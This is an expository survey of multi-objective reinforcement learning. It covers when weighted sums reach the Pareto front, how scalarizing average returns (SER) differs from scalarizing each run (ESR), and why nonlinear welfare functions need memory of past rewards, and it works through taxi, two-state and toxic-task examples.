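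The occupancy measures are therefore exactly the non-negative solutions of finitely many linear equations. They form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and so do the value vectors. Policies with memory satisfy the same balance equations, so they add no new value vectors. Each corner of the value set is the only best point for some weights, possibly negative ones. For every choice of weights, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, so each corner is the value vector of such a policy.

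When the number of steps is fixed, as in the taxi problem, the state has to include the time. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) does this by giving every period its own copy of the states. The taxi then needs to randomize only in its first slot, and afterwards it gives rides wherever it is.

The value set now equals its convex hull, so no point in the hull dominates a vector on the Pareto front. By the separating hyperplane argument, each vector on the front therefore maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of non-negative weights, which completes the proof.

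### Two states, four deterministic policies

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, brought this result into the debate about weighted sums. They argue that for more than a decade researchers had rejected weighted sums because they wrongly believed the value sets of stationary policies were irregular in shape. They give their own proof of the result, but also derive it from older mathematics, the convexity of occupancy measures, which Kallenberg proved in 1983.

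Their running example has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. Whichever action the agent takes, it stays in its current state with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to the other. The actions give rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state, and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second. Starting from the first state, the agent's value is 1.5 times the reward for its action there plus 0.5 times the reward for its action in the second state.

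| Reward chosen in the first state | Reward chosen in the second state | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) |

None of these four policies dominates another, but no weights select the last one, (10, 2.5). It beats (12.5, 2) only if the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, and it beats (6.5, 8) only if that weight is above 0.61. Randomizing removes the problem, as it did for the taxi. If the agent always takes (10, 1) in the second state and takes (1, 5) in the first state with probability 5/12, its value is (10, 4.5), which dominates (10, 2.5).

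Lu and colleagues' own proof starts from the fact that, with one reward, changing what the agent does in a single state can always improve a policy that isn't optimal. With several rewards, improving a policy may require changes in more than one state. For example, the policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 in both states is worth (8.25, 5.25). Any change in only one state raises one objective and lowers the other. But raising the probability of (1, 5) to 0.6 and the probability of (10, 1) to 1 gives a value of (8.9, 5.6), which is better on both objectives.

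They proved that if a policy is not optimal for any weights, including negative ones, then changing it slightly in several states at once can move its value in any direction. Every point on the straight line between two such values is therefore the value of some policy, which makes the set of values convex.

Their theorem allows some of the weights to be zero. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) strengthened it in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* by showing that strictly positive weights are enough to reach every point on the front. This result depends on the value set having flat sides, since a point at the end of a rounded front can require a zero weight. Conversely, strictly positive weights always give a policy on the front, but a zero weight may give one that is only weakly optimal.

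### Corners and ties

In the two-state example, a weight below 1/6 on the first objective selects (4, 8.5), a weight between 1/6 and 1/2 selects (6.5, 8), and a weight above 1/2 selects (12.5, 2). Other policies are optimal only when the weight is exactly 1/6 or 1/2, where all the points on one edge of the value set tie. Almost every choice of weights therefore leads to a corner, even though almost every point on the front lies between corners.

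Lu and colleagues see two practical obstacles here. First, most algorithms favour deterministic policies, so they return a corner even where stochastic policies are equally good. Second, a designer who wanted a point on an edge would need exactly the right weight, because a tiny error in the weight or in the estimated values moves the result to a corner. Even with the exact weight, the designer cannot control which policy on that edge the algorithm returns.

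Designers can also compute the corners first and then mix them. Roijers and colleagues warn that only neighbouring corners should be mixed. For example, an even mixture of (4, 8.5) and (12.5, 2) is worth (8.25, 5.25), which (8.9, 5.6) dominates. Neighbours are easy to identify with two objectives, but with three the front consists of flat faces, and a list of corners does not directly show which of them share a face.

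*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* gives an algorithm for tracing these faces when the transitions and rewards are known. Apart from rare coincidences, the policies at neighbouring corners differ in the action of just one state. In the two-state example, moving from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) changes only the second state's action, and moving from there to (12.5, 2) changes only the first's. The algorithm first solves one weighted-sum problem to find a corner. It then evaluates all policies that differ from that corner's policy in one state, keeps the faces that belong to the front, and repeats this search from each new corner.

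A nonlinear scalarization function can have its optimum in the middle of a face. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for long-run average costs, reaching such a point may require randomizing in as many states as there are objectives. For the taxi, the Nash welfare of the average rides is their product, $3p \times (2-2p) = 6p(1-p)$, which is greatest for the fair coin, $p = 1/2$. Under the weighted sum with weights 0.4 and 0.6, every coin is optimal, including the fair one.

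### Fair outcomes within reach of weighted sums

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses a welfare function that sorts the components and gives the largest weight to the smallest. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this generalized Gini function scores (3, 0) at 0.9, (0, 2) at 0.6 and (1, 1) at 1. It therefore selects the balanced plan, (1, 1), from the eight fixed plans, which a weighted sum cannot do.

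The function is concave and piecewise linear because it equals the smallest of the weighted sums over all orderings of the weights. The paper contains a proposition that, for such functions, some policy in the convex coverage set is always optimal. The taxi's eight plans show that this fails if only deterministic policies are allowed. It holds if a coin toss can choose between policies, provided the coverage set includes the edges. The best coin lands heads with probability 0.4, which gives an average of (1.2, 1.2) and a welfare of 1.2. This point lies on the line whose points tie under the weights 0.4 and 0.6.

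On a convex value set, any function that increases in every objective, concave or not, has its optimum on the Pareto front, and some weights make that point optimal for a weighted sum too. But the designer usually has to find the optimum before working out those weights. For a smooth concave function, the weights are proportional to its slopes at the optimum. The sum of logarithms has slopes of 1/1.5 and 1/1 at the fair coin's (1.5, 1), which again gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. With different rewards, the same idea of fairness would require different weights, so the designer can't choose the weights from that idea alone.

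### Choosing a point on an edge

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward. They add the same bonus to every objective, and its size depends on how the policy spreads its choices in the current state:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}}(s,a) = \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \alpha\, f\big(\pi(s)\big)\,(1,\dots,1)$$

Here $f$ is a strongly concave function, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. They use entropy for $f$, which is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus bends the flat edges outward, so each set of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, which changes continuously with the weights.

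For the taxi, let the only random choice be the one between (3, 0) and (0, 2), and let $w$ be the weight on A. The agent then maximizes

$$3wp + 2(1-w)(1-p) + \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(5w-2)/\alpha}}$$

Between $w = 0.39$ and $w = 0.41$, the probability of serving A jumps from 0 to 1 without the bonus, but rises only from 0.475 to 0.525 with $\alpha = 0.5$. However, the policy with the bonus no longer quite maximizes the original score. At $w = 0.6$, always serving A would give the maximum score of 1.8, but with this bonus the taxi serves A only 88% of the time and scores 1.68. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this loss but makes the policy more sensitive to the weights.

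Lu and colleagues built the bonus into a learning algorithm called CAPQL. On their two-state problem, a version without the bonus jumped erratically around the corners, while CAPQL with $\alpha = 0.5$ traced nearly the whole front of the modified problem. On four simulated robots, CAPQL achieved higher average weighted returns than earlier methods based on weighted sums. The robot test provides little evidence about the edges, because for any weights some corner already has the highest weighted return.

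Qiu and colleagues accept the convexity theorem but dispute that it makes weighted sums a good choice. They point out that the theorem does not apply to deterministic policies. They also want a user's stated preferences to determine the result, but on an edge one set of weights fits infinitely many outcomes.

They recommend Chebyshev scalarization because it can single out each point. In the taxi example, with the ideal point (3, 2) and the weights 0.4 and 0.6, a coin with probability $p$ of heads has weighted shortfalls of $1.2(1-p)$ in A and $1.2p$ in B. The larger of the two is smallest at $p = 1/2$, so these weights select only the fair coin, and other weights select other coins. The weighted sum with the same weights gives every coin the same value, 1.2.

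Ordinary Q-learning cannot reliably minimize a Chebyshev score, which is nonlinear, so Qiu and colleagues turn the problem into a series of weighted-sum problems, using a second set of weights that the algorithm adjusts during training. At each step, the algorithm shifts these weights towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall, then improves the policy for the resulting weighted sum. The number of training episodes it needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. The method produces stochastic policies, and Qiu and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic ones as an open problem.

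Chebyshev scalarization can also give a good policy the same score as a weakly dominated one. A smoothed version of the formula avoids this if all weights are positive. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to policies that must respect safety constraints, and finds that taking one solution for each set of positive weights is enough to recover every value vector on the safe front. The proof again relies on stochastic policies.

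### Schedules instead of coins

Tossing a coin between policies is sometimes unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of treating a patient, where it may be unethical to let chance decide. Grand-Clément adds that doctors may find a randomized policy hard to accept, because it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator.

A schedule can sometimes do the work of a coin. D. J. White showed in 1982 that deterministic policies that are not stationary can dominate stationary ones that no other deterministic stationary policy dominates. Roijers and colleagues adapt his example. There is one state, and three actions pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action is worth (10, 10). Alternating between the other two, starting with (3, 0), is worth

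$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right) \approx (15.8,\ 14.2)$$

The alternating policy dominates the third action whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. In that range, suitable schedules can reach every point on the line between the two extreme policies. No single step is worth more than all later steps together, so later steps can always correct the balance. The taxi cannot use such schedules because its moves have deterministic results, so its eight plans already include everything a deterministic policy can do, with or without memory.

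Memory of past states can add further outcomes when transitions are random. White had also proposed a Bellman equation for sets of value vectors. For each action, it combines the reward with one vector for every possible next state, and it keeps the undominated results. *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension* (Mifrani, 2023) tests this equation on a problem with two states, two actions and three decisions. The 64 deterministic policies that depend only on the current state and the time give six undominated value vectors, but the equation gives thirteen. The other seven require the agent's last decision to depend also on the previous state. Mifrani proved that White's equation is correct for deterministic policies that can remember past states.

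In some continuous problems, the state can replace the coin. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that deterministic policies are enough, even with several criteria, in models where no single state has a positive probability. Intuitively, the agent can base its choice on an irrelevant detail of the state, such as the last digits of a temperature reading, which are as unpredictable as a coin toss.

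### When the claim holds

Whether weighted sums miss part of the front depends on the policies available. For finite problems in which the scalarization function applies to average returns (SER), the answers are:

| Policies available | Can weighted sums miss part of the front? |
|---|---|
| Deterministic and stationary | Yes, for example (10, 2.5) in the two-state problem |
| Deterministic with memory | Yes, for example (1, 1) in the taxi problem, although memory closes the gap in White's |
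| Stochastic and stationary | No, but all points on an edge tie |
| Stochastic with memory, including mixtures | No, because these policies achieve the same averages |

The two negative answers require that all objectives share one discount factor and that every stationary stochastic policy be available. Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 2006 proof by Chatterjee and colleagues that stationary stochastic policies suffice when the discount factor is shared. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, rely on the convexity theorem to justify weighted sums for neural networks, although these networks can represent only some stationary stochastic policies.

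The starting state, or its distribution, must also be fixed. Lu and colleagues show that the result changes if a policy has to be at least as good from every state to count as better than another. In their example, no policy is better in this sense than the one that chooses each action with probability 1/2. Yet that policy isn't optimal for any weights, and if only the first state counts, (8.9, 5.6) dominates it. The two notions of efficiency converge as the discount factor approaches 1.

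The theorem also covers only average returns. If we apply the scalarization function to each run before averaging (ESR), two policies with the same average return can have different scores. The taxi's fair coin averages (1.5, 1), but each run gives either three rides to A and none to B, or two to B and none to A. The plan worth (1, 1), which the coin dominates on average, is the only one of the eight that serves both neighbourhoods in every run.

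## One choice on which averaging first and scoring first disagree

The taxi's coin toss may or may not treat the two neighbourhoods fairly, depending on whether the designer applies the scalarization function to the average return (SER) or to the return of each run (ESR). *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two criteria in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

The agent takes two steps. The first pays (0, 0). On the second, the agent chooses among three actions with these rewards:

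- $a_1$: (9, 1)
- $a_2$: (4, 4)
- $a_3$: (1, 9)

Because the first step gives no reward, these vectors are also the returns. The scalarization function is the logarithmic form of Nash welfare, $u(\mathbf{v}) = \log v_1 + \log v_2$.

Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities of the three actions. Under SER, the agent maximizes the score of its average return:

$$\log(9p_1 + 4p_2 + p_3) + \log(p_1 + 4p_2 + 9p_3)$$

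The two averages inside the logarithms add up to $10 - 2p_2$. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the product here is at most $(5 - p_2)^2$. The product reaches its maximum of 25 when $p_2 = 0$ and $p_1 = p_3 = 1/2$. The best policy under SER therefore picks each of the two extreme actions with probability 1/2, which gives an average return of (5, 5).

Under ESR, the agent maximizes the average score of its returns:

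$$p_1 \log 9 + p_2 \log 16 + p_3 \log 9$$

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best policy always takes $a_2$. A weighted sum with weight $w$ on the first objective gives the three actions scores of $1 + 8w$, $4$ and $9 - 8w$. The first or the last score is always at least 5, so $a_2$ never has the highest score under a weighted sum.

| Criterion | Best policy | Score of the average return | Average score of the returns |
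|---|---|---|---|
| SER | $a_1$ or $a_3$, each with probability 1/2 | $\log 25 \approx 3.22$ | $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ |
| ESR | $a_2$ | $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ | $\log 16 \approx 2.77$ |
| Weighted sum | $a_1$ if $w > 1/2$, $a_3$ if $w < 1/2$ | $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ | $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ |

The two columns differ only for the coin. Its average return scores $\log 5 + \log 5 = \log 25$, but each run ends with (9, 1) or (1, 9), both of which score $\log 9$. At $w = 1/2$, the coin and the two extreme actions all have the same weighted sum.

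SER ranks the coin flip above both actions it chooses between, which conflicts with a standard axiom of rational choice. Under ESR, the best action can depend on rewards the agent has already received, which complicates the choice. If the first step gave a reward of (2, 0), the products would be 11, 24 and 27, and $a_3$ would be best.

### Jensen's inequality

The logarithm is concave: each further unit of return adds less to the score than the one before. For any concave function $u$ and random return $\mathbf{R}$, Jensen's inequality states that

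$$\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})] \le u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}])$$

The proof uses the fact that a concave function never rises above its tangent. If $\mathbf{m}$ is the average return and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of $u$ at $\mathbf{m}$, then $u(\mathbf{x}) \le u(\mathbf{m}) + \mathbf{g} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m})$ for every return $\mathbf{x}$. Averaging both sides over runs removes the last term, because $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m}$ averages to zero.

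With the coin, each objective gets 9 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. Getting 9 instead of the average of 5 raises the logarithm by 0.59, while getting 1 lowers it by 1.61. The average loss is 0.51 per objective, or 1.02 for both, which is the gap between $\log 25$ and $\log 9$. The inequality gives only the direction of the gap for each policy. The ranking changes because the gap is 1.02 for the coin and zero for the certain action.

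A convex function reverses the inequality. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, compare two lotteries under $u(\mathbf{v}) = v_1^2 + v_2^2$:

| Possible returns | Average return | Score of the average | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) or (2, 3), each with probability 0.5 | (3, 3) | 18 | 19 |
| (1, 3) with probability 0.9, (10, 2) with probability 0.1 | (1.9, 2.9) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

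SER selects the first lottery, while ESR selects the second, even though the second has a lower average on both objectives. For this function, a lottery's ESR score exceeds its SER score by the sum of the variances of its objectives, which is 1 for the first lottery and 7.38 for the second, so ESR rewards spread. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) uses the economists' terms, calling a user with a concave function risk-averse and one with a convex function risk-seeking.

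For the same reason, writing Nash welfare as a product rather than a sum of logarithms can change which policy is selected under ESR, but not under SER. Suppose one policy returns (1, 1) or (6, 6) with equal probability, and another always returns (4, 4). The first policy has the higher average product, 18.5 against 16, but the second has the higher average sum of logarithms, $\log 16$ against $\log 6$. The product can favour the riskier policy because it is not concave, since doubling both components quadruples it.

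### One patient or thousands of jobs

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who wants a treatment that is both effective and comfortable, and who scores outcomes by the product of the two. Treatment A is equally likely to be fully effective with no comfort, (1, 0), or fully comfortable with no effect, (0, 1). Treatment B always yields (0.45, 0.45), a product of 0.2025. The average outcome for A is (0.5, 0.5), a product of 0.25, so SER ranks A above B. But every patient who takes A gets a product of 0, so ESR ranks B higher. A patient who will be treated only once has good reason to use ESR and choose B.

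Mertens and colleagues describe the opposite case, a company whose servers process many video-editing jobs each day. The company cares about average power consumption, throughput and delay. One slow job matters little if others make up for it, so SER fits.

The choice between SER and ESR depends on more than the number of runs. A hospital may give the same treatment to thousands of patients, but each patient lives with one outcome, and a good average doesn't help those whose outcome is bad. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues make a similar distinction for a power station. If the regulator limits total emissions over a year, a clean day can offset a dirty one, so SER is appropriate. If the regulator fines the station for every day above a limit, the operator should score each day separately and use ESR.

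The same journey can call for either criterion, depending on the traveller. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, contrast two commuters. One has a monthly travel budget and wants to be on time at least 75% of the time, so they can average over the month before scoring. The other cannot be late on any day, so they have to score each trip.

### Scoring every step

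A designer can also apply the function before any rewards accumulate, by scoring the reward vector of each step and adding up the scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u(\mathbf{r}_t)\Big]$$

The reward at each step is then a single number, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies even if $u$ is nonlinear. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with a car that hits obstacles. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of impact, but many light bumps don't add up to one violent crash, so it makes sense to score each impact separately.

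Step-level scoring works poorly when the goal is balance over time. In the taxi problem, no single step serves both neighbourhoods, so the product of the components is 0 at every step and all eight plans tie.

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need all three criteria, because harm can build up over different periods. Their example is a company that assigns three employees to three tasks with toxic substances, one task each per day, for 30 days. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. The employees have skill levels of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and a more skilled employee takes in less of the substance. Apart from random noise, the daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the employee's skill:

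| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Employee 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Employee 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each employee's dose, with a minus sign, is one objective. Two S-shaped functions turn doses into scores between 0 and 1 per employee, which are then summed over the three:

$$u_{\text{day}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.5(d_i - 25)}}, \qquad u_{\text{month}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.02(D_i - 400)}}$$

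Here $d_i$ is a daily dose and $D_i$ is a monthly total. Step-level scoring applies $u_{\text{day}}$ to each day's doses to guard against acute poisoning. ESR applies $u_{\text{month}}$ to each month's totals, and SER applies it to the average totals over many months, which represent chronic exposure. A combined objective multiplies the average daily score by the ESR and SER scores.

Mertens and colleagues trained a different algorithm for each objective, with three random seeds, and obtained four kinds of schedule:

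- Step-level scoring mostly kept employees on the tasks that suited their skill.
- ESR led to a rotation that held all three near the monthly threshold of 400, sometimes at the cost of a high daily dose.
- SER rotated employees 1 and 2 to keep them below the threshold, and sacrificed employee 3.
- The combined objective put employee 3 on the most toxic task even more often than SER did.

They take the last result as a warning that the company needs more staff or better protection, which an employer who looked only at the ESR or step-level schedule might miss.

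The published formulas support only part of this reading. The table below shows scores for three simple schedules without the noise, so SER and ESR give the same monthly score. In the rotation, each employee does the task of the same number for 16 days, employees 2 and 3 swap tasks for 6 days, and employees 2, 3 and 1 do tasks 1, 2 and 3 respectively for 8 days.

| Schedule | Monthly doses of employees 1, 2 and 3 | Average daily score | Monthly score | Combined score |
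|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each employee on the task of the same number | 525, 300, 240 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 10.9 |
| Employee 3 on task 1, employee 1 on task 2, employee 2 on task 3 | 187.5, 120, 1,680 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 7.9 |
| Rotation that evens out the doses | 405, 408, 408 | 2.73 | 1.40 | 5.3 |

The step-level and SER results agree with these figures, but the ESR result does not, because holding everyone near 400 scores well below sacrificing employee 3. The noise shifts a monthly total by only a few dozen units, too little to reverse that order. The combined objective should also favour the first schedule over the sacrifice. Two of the four algorithms therefore probably did not find the best policy, and the difference between the ESR and SER schedules may be due more to the algorithms than to the criteria.

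The sacrifice also depends on how the formulas combine the employees' scores. Because $u_{\text{month}}$ adds them, keeping two employees safe can outweigh serious harm to a third. Taking the minimum over employees instead would remove that incentive under any of the criteria.

This does not undermine the argument that one decision can have effects over several periods. Mertens and colleagues mention a company that wants a low average time per order but also fears bad reviews after a few very long waits. They also mention radiotherapy, where doctors spread the dose over several sessions to spare healthy organs, but the total must be enough to kill the tumour.

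### One function inside the average and one outside

Kim and colleagues place SER and ESR in a single formula:

$$J(\pi) = G\big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{R})]\big)$$

The inner function $F$ turns the return of each run into one or more scores. The expectation averages each score over runs, and the outer function $G$ combines the averages into one number. If $F$ leaves the return unchanged and $G$ is concave, the formula gives the usual form of SER. If $F$ is nonlinear and $G$ only adds up the averages, it gives ESR. If both are linear, the result is a weighted sum.

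In the new case, both functions are nonlinear. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that ESR on its own can express only expected utilities. These include the probability that a return exceeds a threshold, which is the average of a function that equals 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) includes it among the expected utilities. But ESR cannot express a preference for balance between several such averages, because it has no function outside the expectation.

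Kim and colleagues show the difference with a simulated four-legged robot whose two objectives are movement in two perpendicular directions. Their inner function is an exponential, which makes the robot specialize within each run by rewarding it for going far in one direction. With a linear outer function $G$, the robot specialized in the same direction in every run, even with equal weights. With a sum of logarithms as $G$, the direction varied across runs, and the robot went one way in 67% of them and the other way in 33%.

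The formula also allows a gradual passage from ESR to SER. For a parameter $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, Kim and colleagues use

$$F_i(\mathbf{R}) = \frac{R_i^{\alpha} - 1}{\alpha}, \qquad G(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_i \frac{v_i^{1-\alpha} - 1}{1-\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ falls to 0, $F$ becomes the logarithm and $G$ becomes a plain sum, up to a constant, so the result is ESR. As $\alpha$ rises to 1, the logarithm moves outside the expectation.

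In the two-step problem, the choice depends on whether the average of $R_i^{\alpha}$ is larger under the fair coin, where it is $(9^{\alpha} + 1)/2$, or under the balanced action, where it is $4^{\alpha}$. The policies tie at $\alpha = 1/2$, where both values are 2. The balanced action is better for smaller $\alpha$ and the coin for larger $\alpha$, and because there are only three actions, the better policy changes abruptly at $1/2$.

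A larger test, Fair-Taxi, gave a more gradual change. A taxi has 50 steps to carry passengers from two groups whose routes lie far apart, and the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. The ESR policy served both groups in every run. The SER policy served only one group per run and varied which one, and intermediate values of $\alpha$ mixed the two patterns. Each policy did poorly by the other's standard:

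| Trained for | ESR score | SER score |
|---|---|---|
| ESR | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.19 | 1.75 |
| SER | 0.11 | 1.80 |

The intermediate policy is much closer to SER than to ESR, so setting $\alpha$ halfway between the two does not guarantee an even compromise.

The formula can also express the combined objective for the toxic tasks if the designer adds the daily score to the reward vector as a fourth component. However, Kim and colleagues' algorithm requires a concave outer function, and the outer function would then not be concave.

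### Comparing policies before anyone knows the function

Under SER, an algorithm that prepares a set of policies for a user with unknown preferences can discard any policy whose average return is dominated, provided the user always prefers more of each objective. Under ESR, this can discard the best policy. In the two-step problem, the coin's average return of (5, 5) dominates (4, 4), but a user with logarithmic Nash welfare prefers (4, 4). The algorithm must therefore keep each policy's whole distribution of returns under ESR.

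Hayes and colleagues, who devised the two lotteries above, compare distributions through their cumulative probabilities. Let $P(\mathbf{X} \le \mathbf{v})$ be the probability that a policy's return $\mathbf{X}$ is no higher than $\mathbf{v}$ on any objective. The policy dominates another with return $\mathbf{Y}$ if

$$P(\mathbf{X} \le \mathbf{v}) \le P(\mathbf{Y} \le \mathbf{v}) \ \text{ for all } \mathbf{v}, \quad \text{with strict inequality for some } \mathbf{v}$$

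They tested this rule on a choice among five options with random rewards. One option yields (5, 4) with probability 0.6 and otherwise (0, 1), for an average of (3, 2.8). Another yields (4, 5) with probability 0.3 and otherwise (2, 0), for an average of (2.6, 1.5). The first has the better average on both objectives and is the only option on the Pareto front. But the second never yields less than 2 on the first objective, while the first yields 0 40% of the time. A user who needs at least 2 on that objective would choose the second, and the distributional rule keeps both.

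Röpke and colleagues use a stricter version, which also requires a strict improvement in the distribution of at least one objective taken alone. They proved that the undominated policies include the whole Pareto front, so the set also works for SER users. This makes the set larger, so they reduce it by also removing policies that a mixture of others dominates.

With two objectives, the guarantee for ESR users covers only functions for which more of one objective never makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. The sum of logarithms meets this condition, but the product in the patient example does not. Suppose one policy yields (2.1, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability, and another yields (2, 2) or (1, 1) with equal probability. The first dominates the second even under the stricter rule, so an algorithm using that rule would discard the second. But the average product is 2.05 for the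 first and 2.5 for the second, so a patient who multiplies effectiveness by comfort would prefer the second.

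## A taxi that must remember whom it has served

Under ESR, the utility function scores the return vector of a whole run, including rewards the agent has already collected. Peng and colleagues show why this matters with an agent that scores returns by the product of two components. From its current state, the agent can collect either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has collected nothing so far, it should take (1, 1), which gives a product of 1 instead of 0. If it has already collected (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so it should take (10, 0). Because the best action depends on past rewards, a table with one action per state cannot be right in both cases.

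### The step that fails

Let $\mathbf{c}$ be the accumulated reward and $\mathbf{G}$ the discounted rewards still to come. With a weighted sum, the agent's problem splits in two:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{G})] = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c} + \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}]$$

With linear scalarization, past rewards add the same constant to every option's score, so they don't affect the choice, as with a single reward. This requires the scores of separate rewards to add up to the score of their total, which Dornheim calls additivity. The product and the Chebyshev rule both lack this property. For example, the product gives 0 to both (0, 10) and (10, 0), but 100 to their sum. For a nonlinear welfare function $W$, the agent therefore has to maximize $\mathbb{E}[W(\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{G})]$ as a whole, and the best policy can change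 with $\mathbf{c}$.

The other half of the Bellman argument survives. Under ESR, the expected score of an action is still the average of the expected scores from the states that may follow, because the averaging comes last. (Under SER this half fails too, since the function applies to an average over all runs.)

Some nonlinear functions don't require the agent to remember past rewards. If $W(\mathbf{v}) = e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}}$ and there is no discounting, the rewards already collected, $\mathbf{c}$, multiply every option's score by the same positive factor, $e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{c}}$, so the order stays the same. But such a function ranks outcomes that are certain exactly as a weighted sum does, so it doesn't help a designer who wants balance.

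### What memory is worth

In the three-slot taxi problem, suppose a stationary policy gives a ride with probability $p$ in A and $q$ in B. The taxi serves both neighbourhoods only if it gives a ride in A, drives to B and gives a ride there, which happens with probability $p(1-p)q$. The product of the two ride counts is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise, so the best stationary policy has $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1$ and earns 1/4 on average. A taxi that remembers whether it has served A can earn 1 every time.

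A clock would do just as well here. Nothing random happens, so the designer can fix the whole run in advance. Fan and colleagues give an example where a clock does not help. It has $n$ users and runs as follows:

1. The environment picks one user at random, each with probability $1/n$, and that user receives a reward of 1.
2. The agent arrives in a state that is the same whoever was picked.
3. The agent chooses one user to leave out, and all the others receive a reward of 1.

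If the agent leaves out the user who already has a reward, everyone ends with 1 and the Nash welfare is 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that user ends with 0 and the Nash welfare is 0. A stationary policy leaves out user $i$ with some fixed probability $p_i$, so its expected Nash welfare is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{n}\, p_i = \frac{1}{n}$$

This holds for every stationary policy, because the $p_i$ sum to 1. Knowing the time doesn't help, because the decision always falls on the same step. A policy that remembers the accumulated reward has an expected welfare of 1, so with ten users, memory raises expected welfare from 0.1 to 1.

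This difference would disappear under SER. If the agent leaves out each user with probability $1/n$, every user receives an average of $1/n + (1 - 1/n) = 1$, so the Nash welfare of the averages is 1. The forgetful policy is perfect by that measure, even though with ten users it leaves somebody with nothing in nine runs out of ten.

Under Nash welfare, memory helps a lot when a mistake can leave a user with nothing, and much less otherwise. If every user starts with one unit, the policy with memory always leaves each user with 2. With two users, a stationary policy reaches (2, 2) half the time and otherwise (3, 1) or (1, 3), which have a Nash welfare of 1.73. Its average is therefore 1.87, or 93% of the best. With ten users it reaches 97%.

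### Moving the past into the state

Peng and colleagues repair the Bellman equation by giving the value function two more arguments, the accumulated reward $\mathbf{c}$ and the number of steps left $t$. Let $H$ be the total number of steps and $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ the reward vector. Then

$$V^*(s, \mathbf{c}, 0) = W(\mathbf{c})$$

$$V^*(s, \mathbf{c}, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\; V^*\big(s',\ \mathbf{c} + \gamma^{H-t}\,\mathbf{r}(s,a),\ t-1\big)$$

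The factor $\gamma^{H-t}$ discounts a reward that arrives after $H-t$ steps. Unlike the ordinary equation, this one adds no reward outside the value function. Rewards go into $\mathbf{c}$, and the agent applies $W$ once, at the end.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With none left, the score is $W(\mathbf{c})$. With $t$ steps left, taking action $a$ adds one reward to the past sum and leaves a problem with $t-1$ steps. The agent can plan separately for each state that may follow, so it can maximize over later actions inside the average. Since $W$ depends on past rewards only through their sum, all histories with the same sum can share one entry. The proof assumes that the reward for an action in a state is fixed. If it were random, the average would also have to run over the possible rewards, because the mean reward is not enough to compute the average of a nonlinear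 function.

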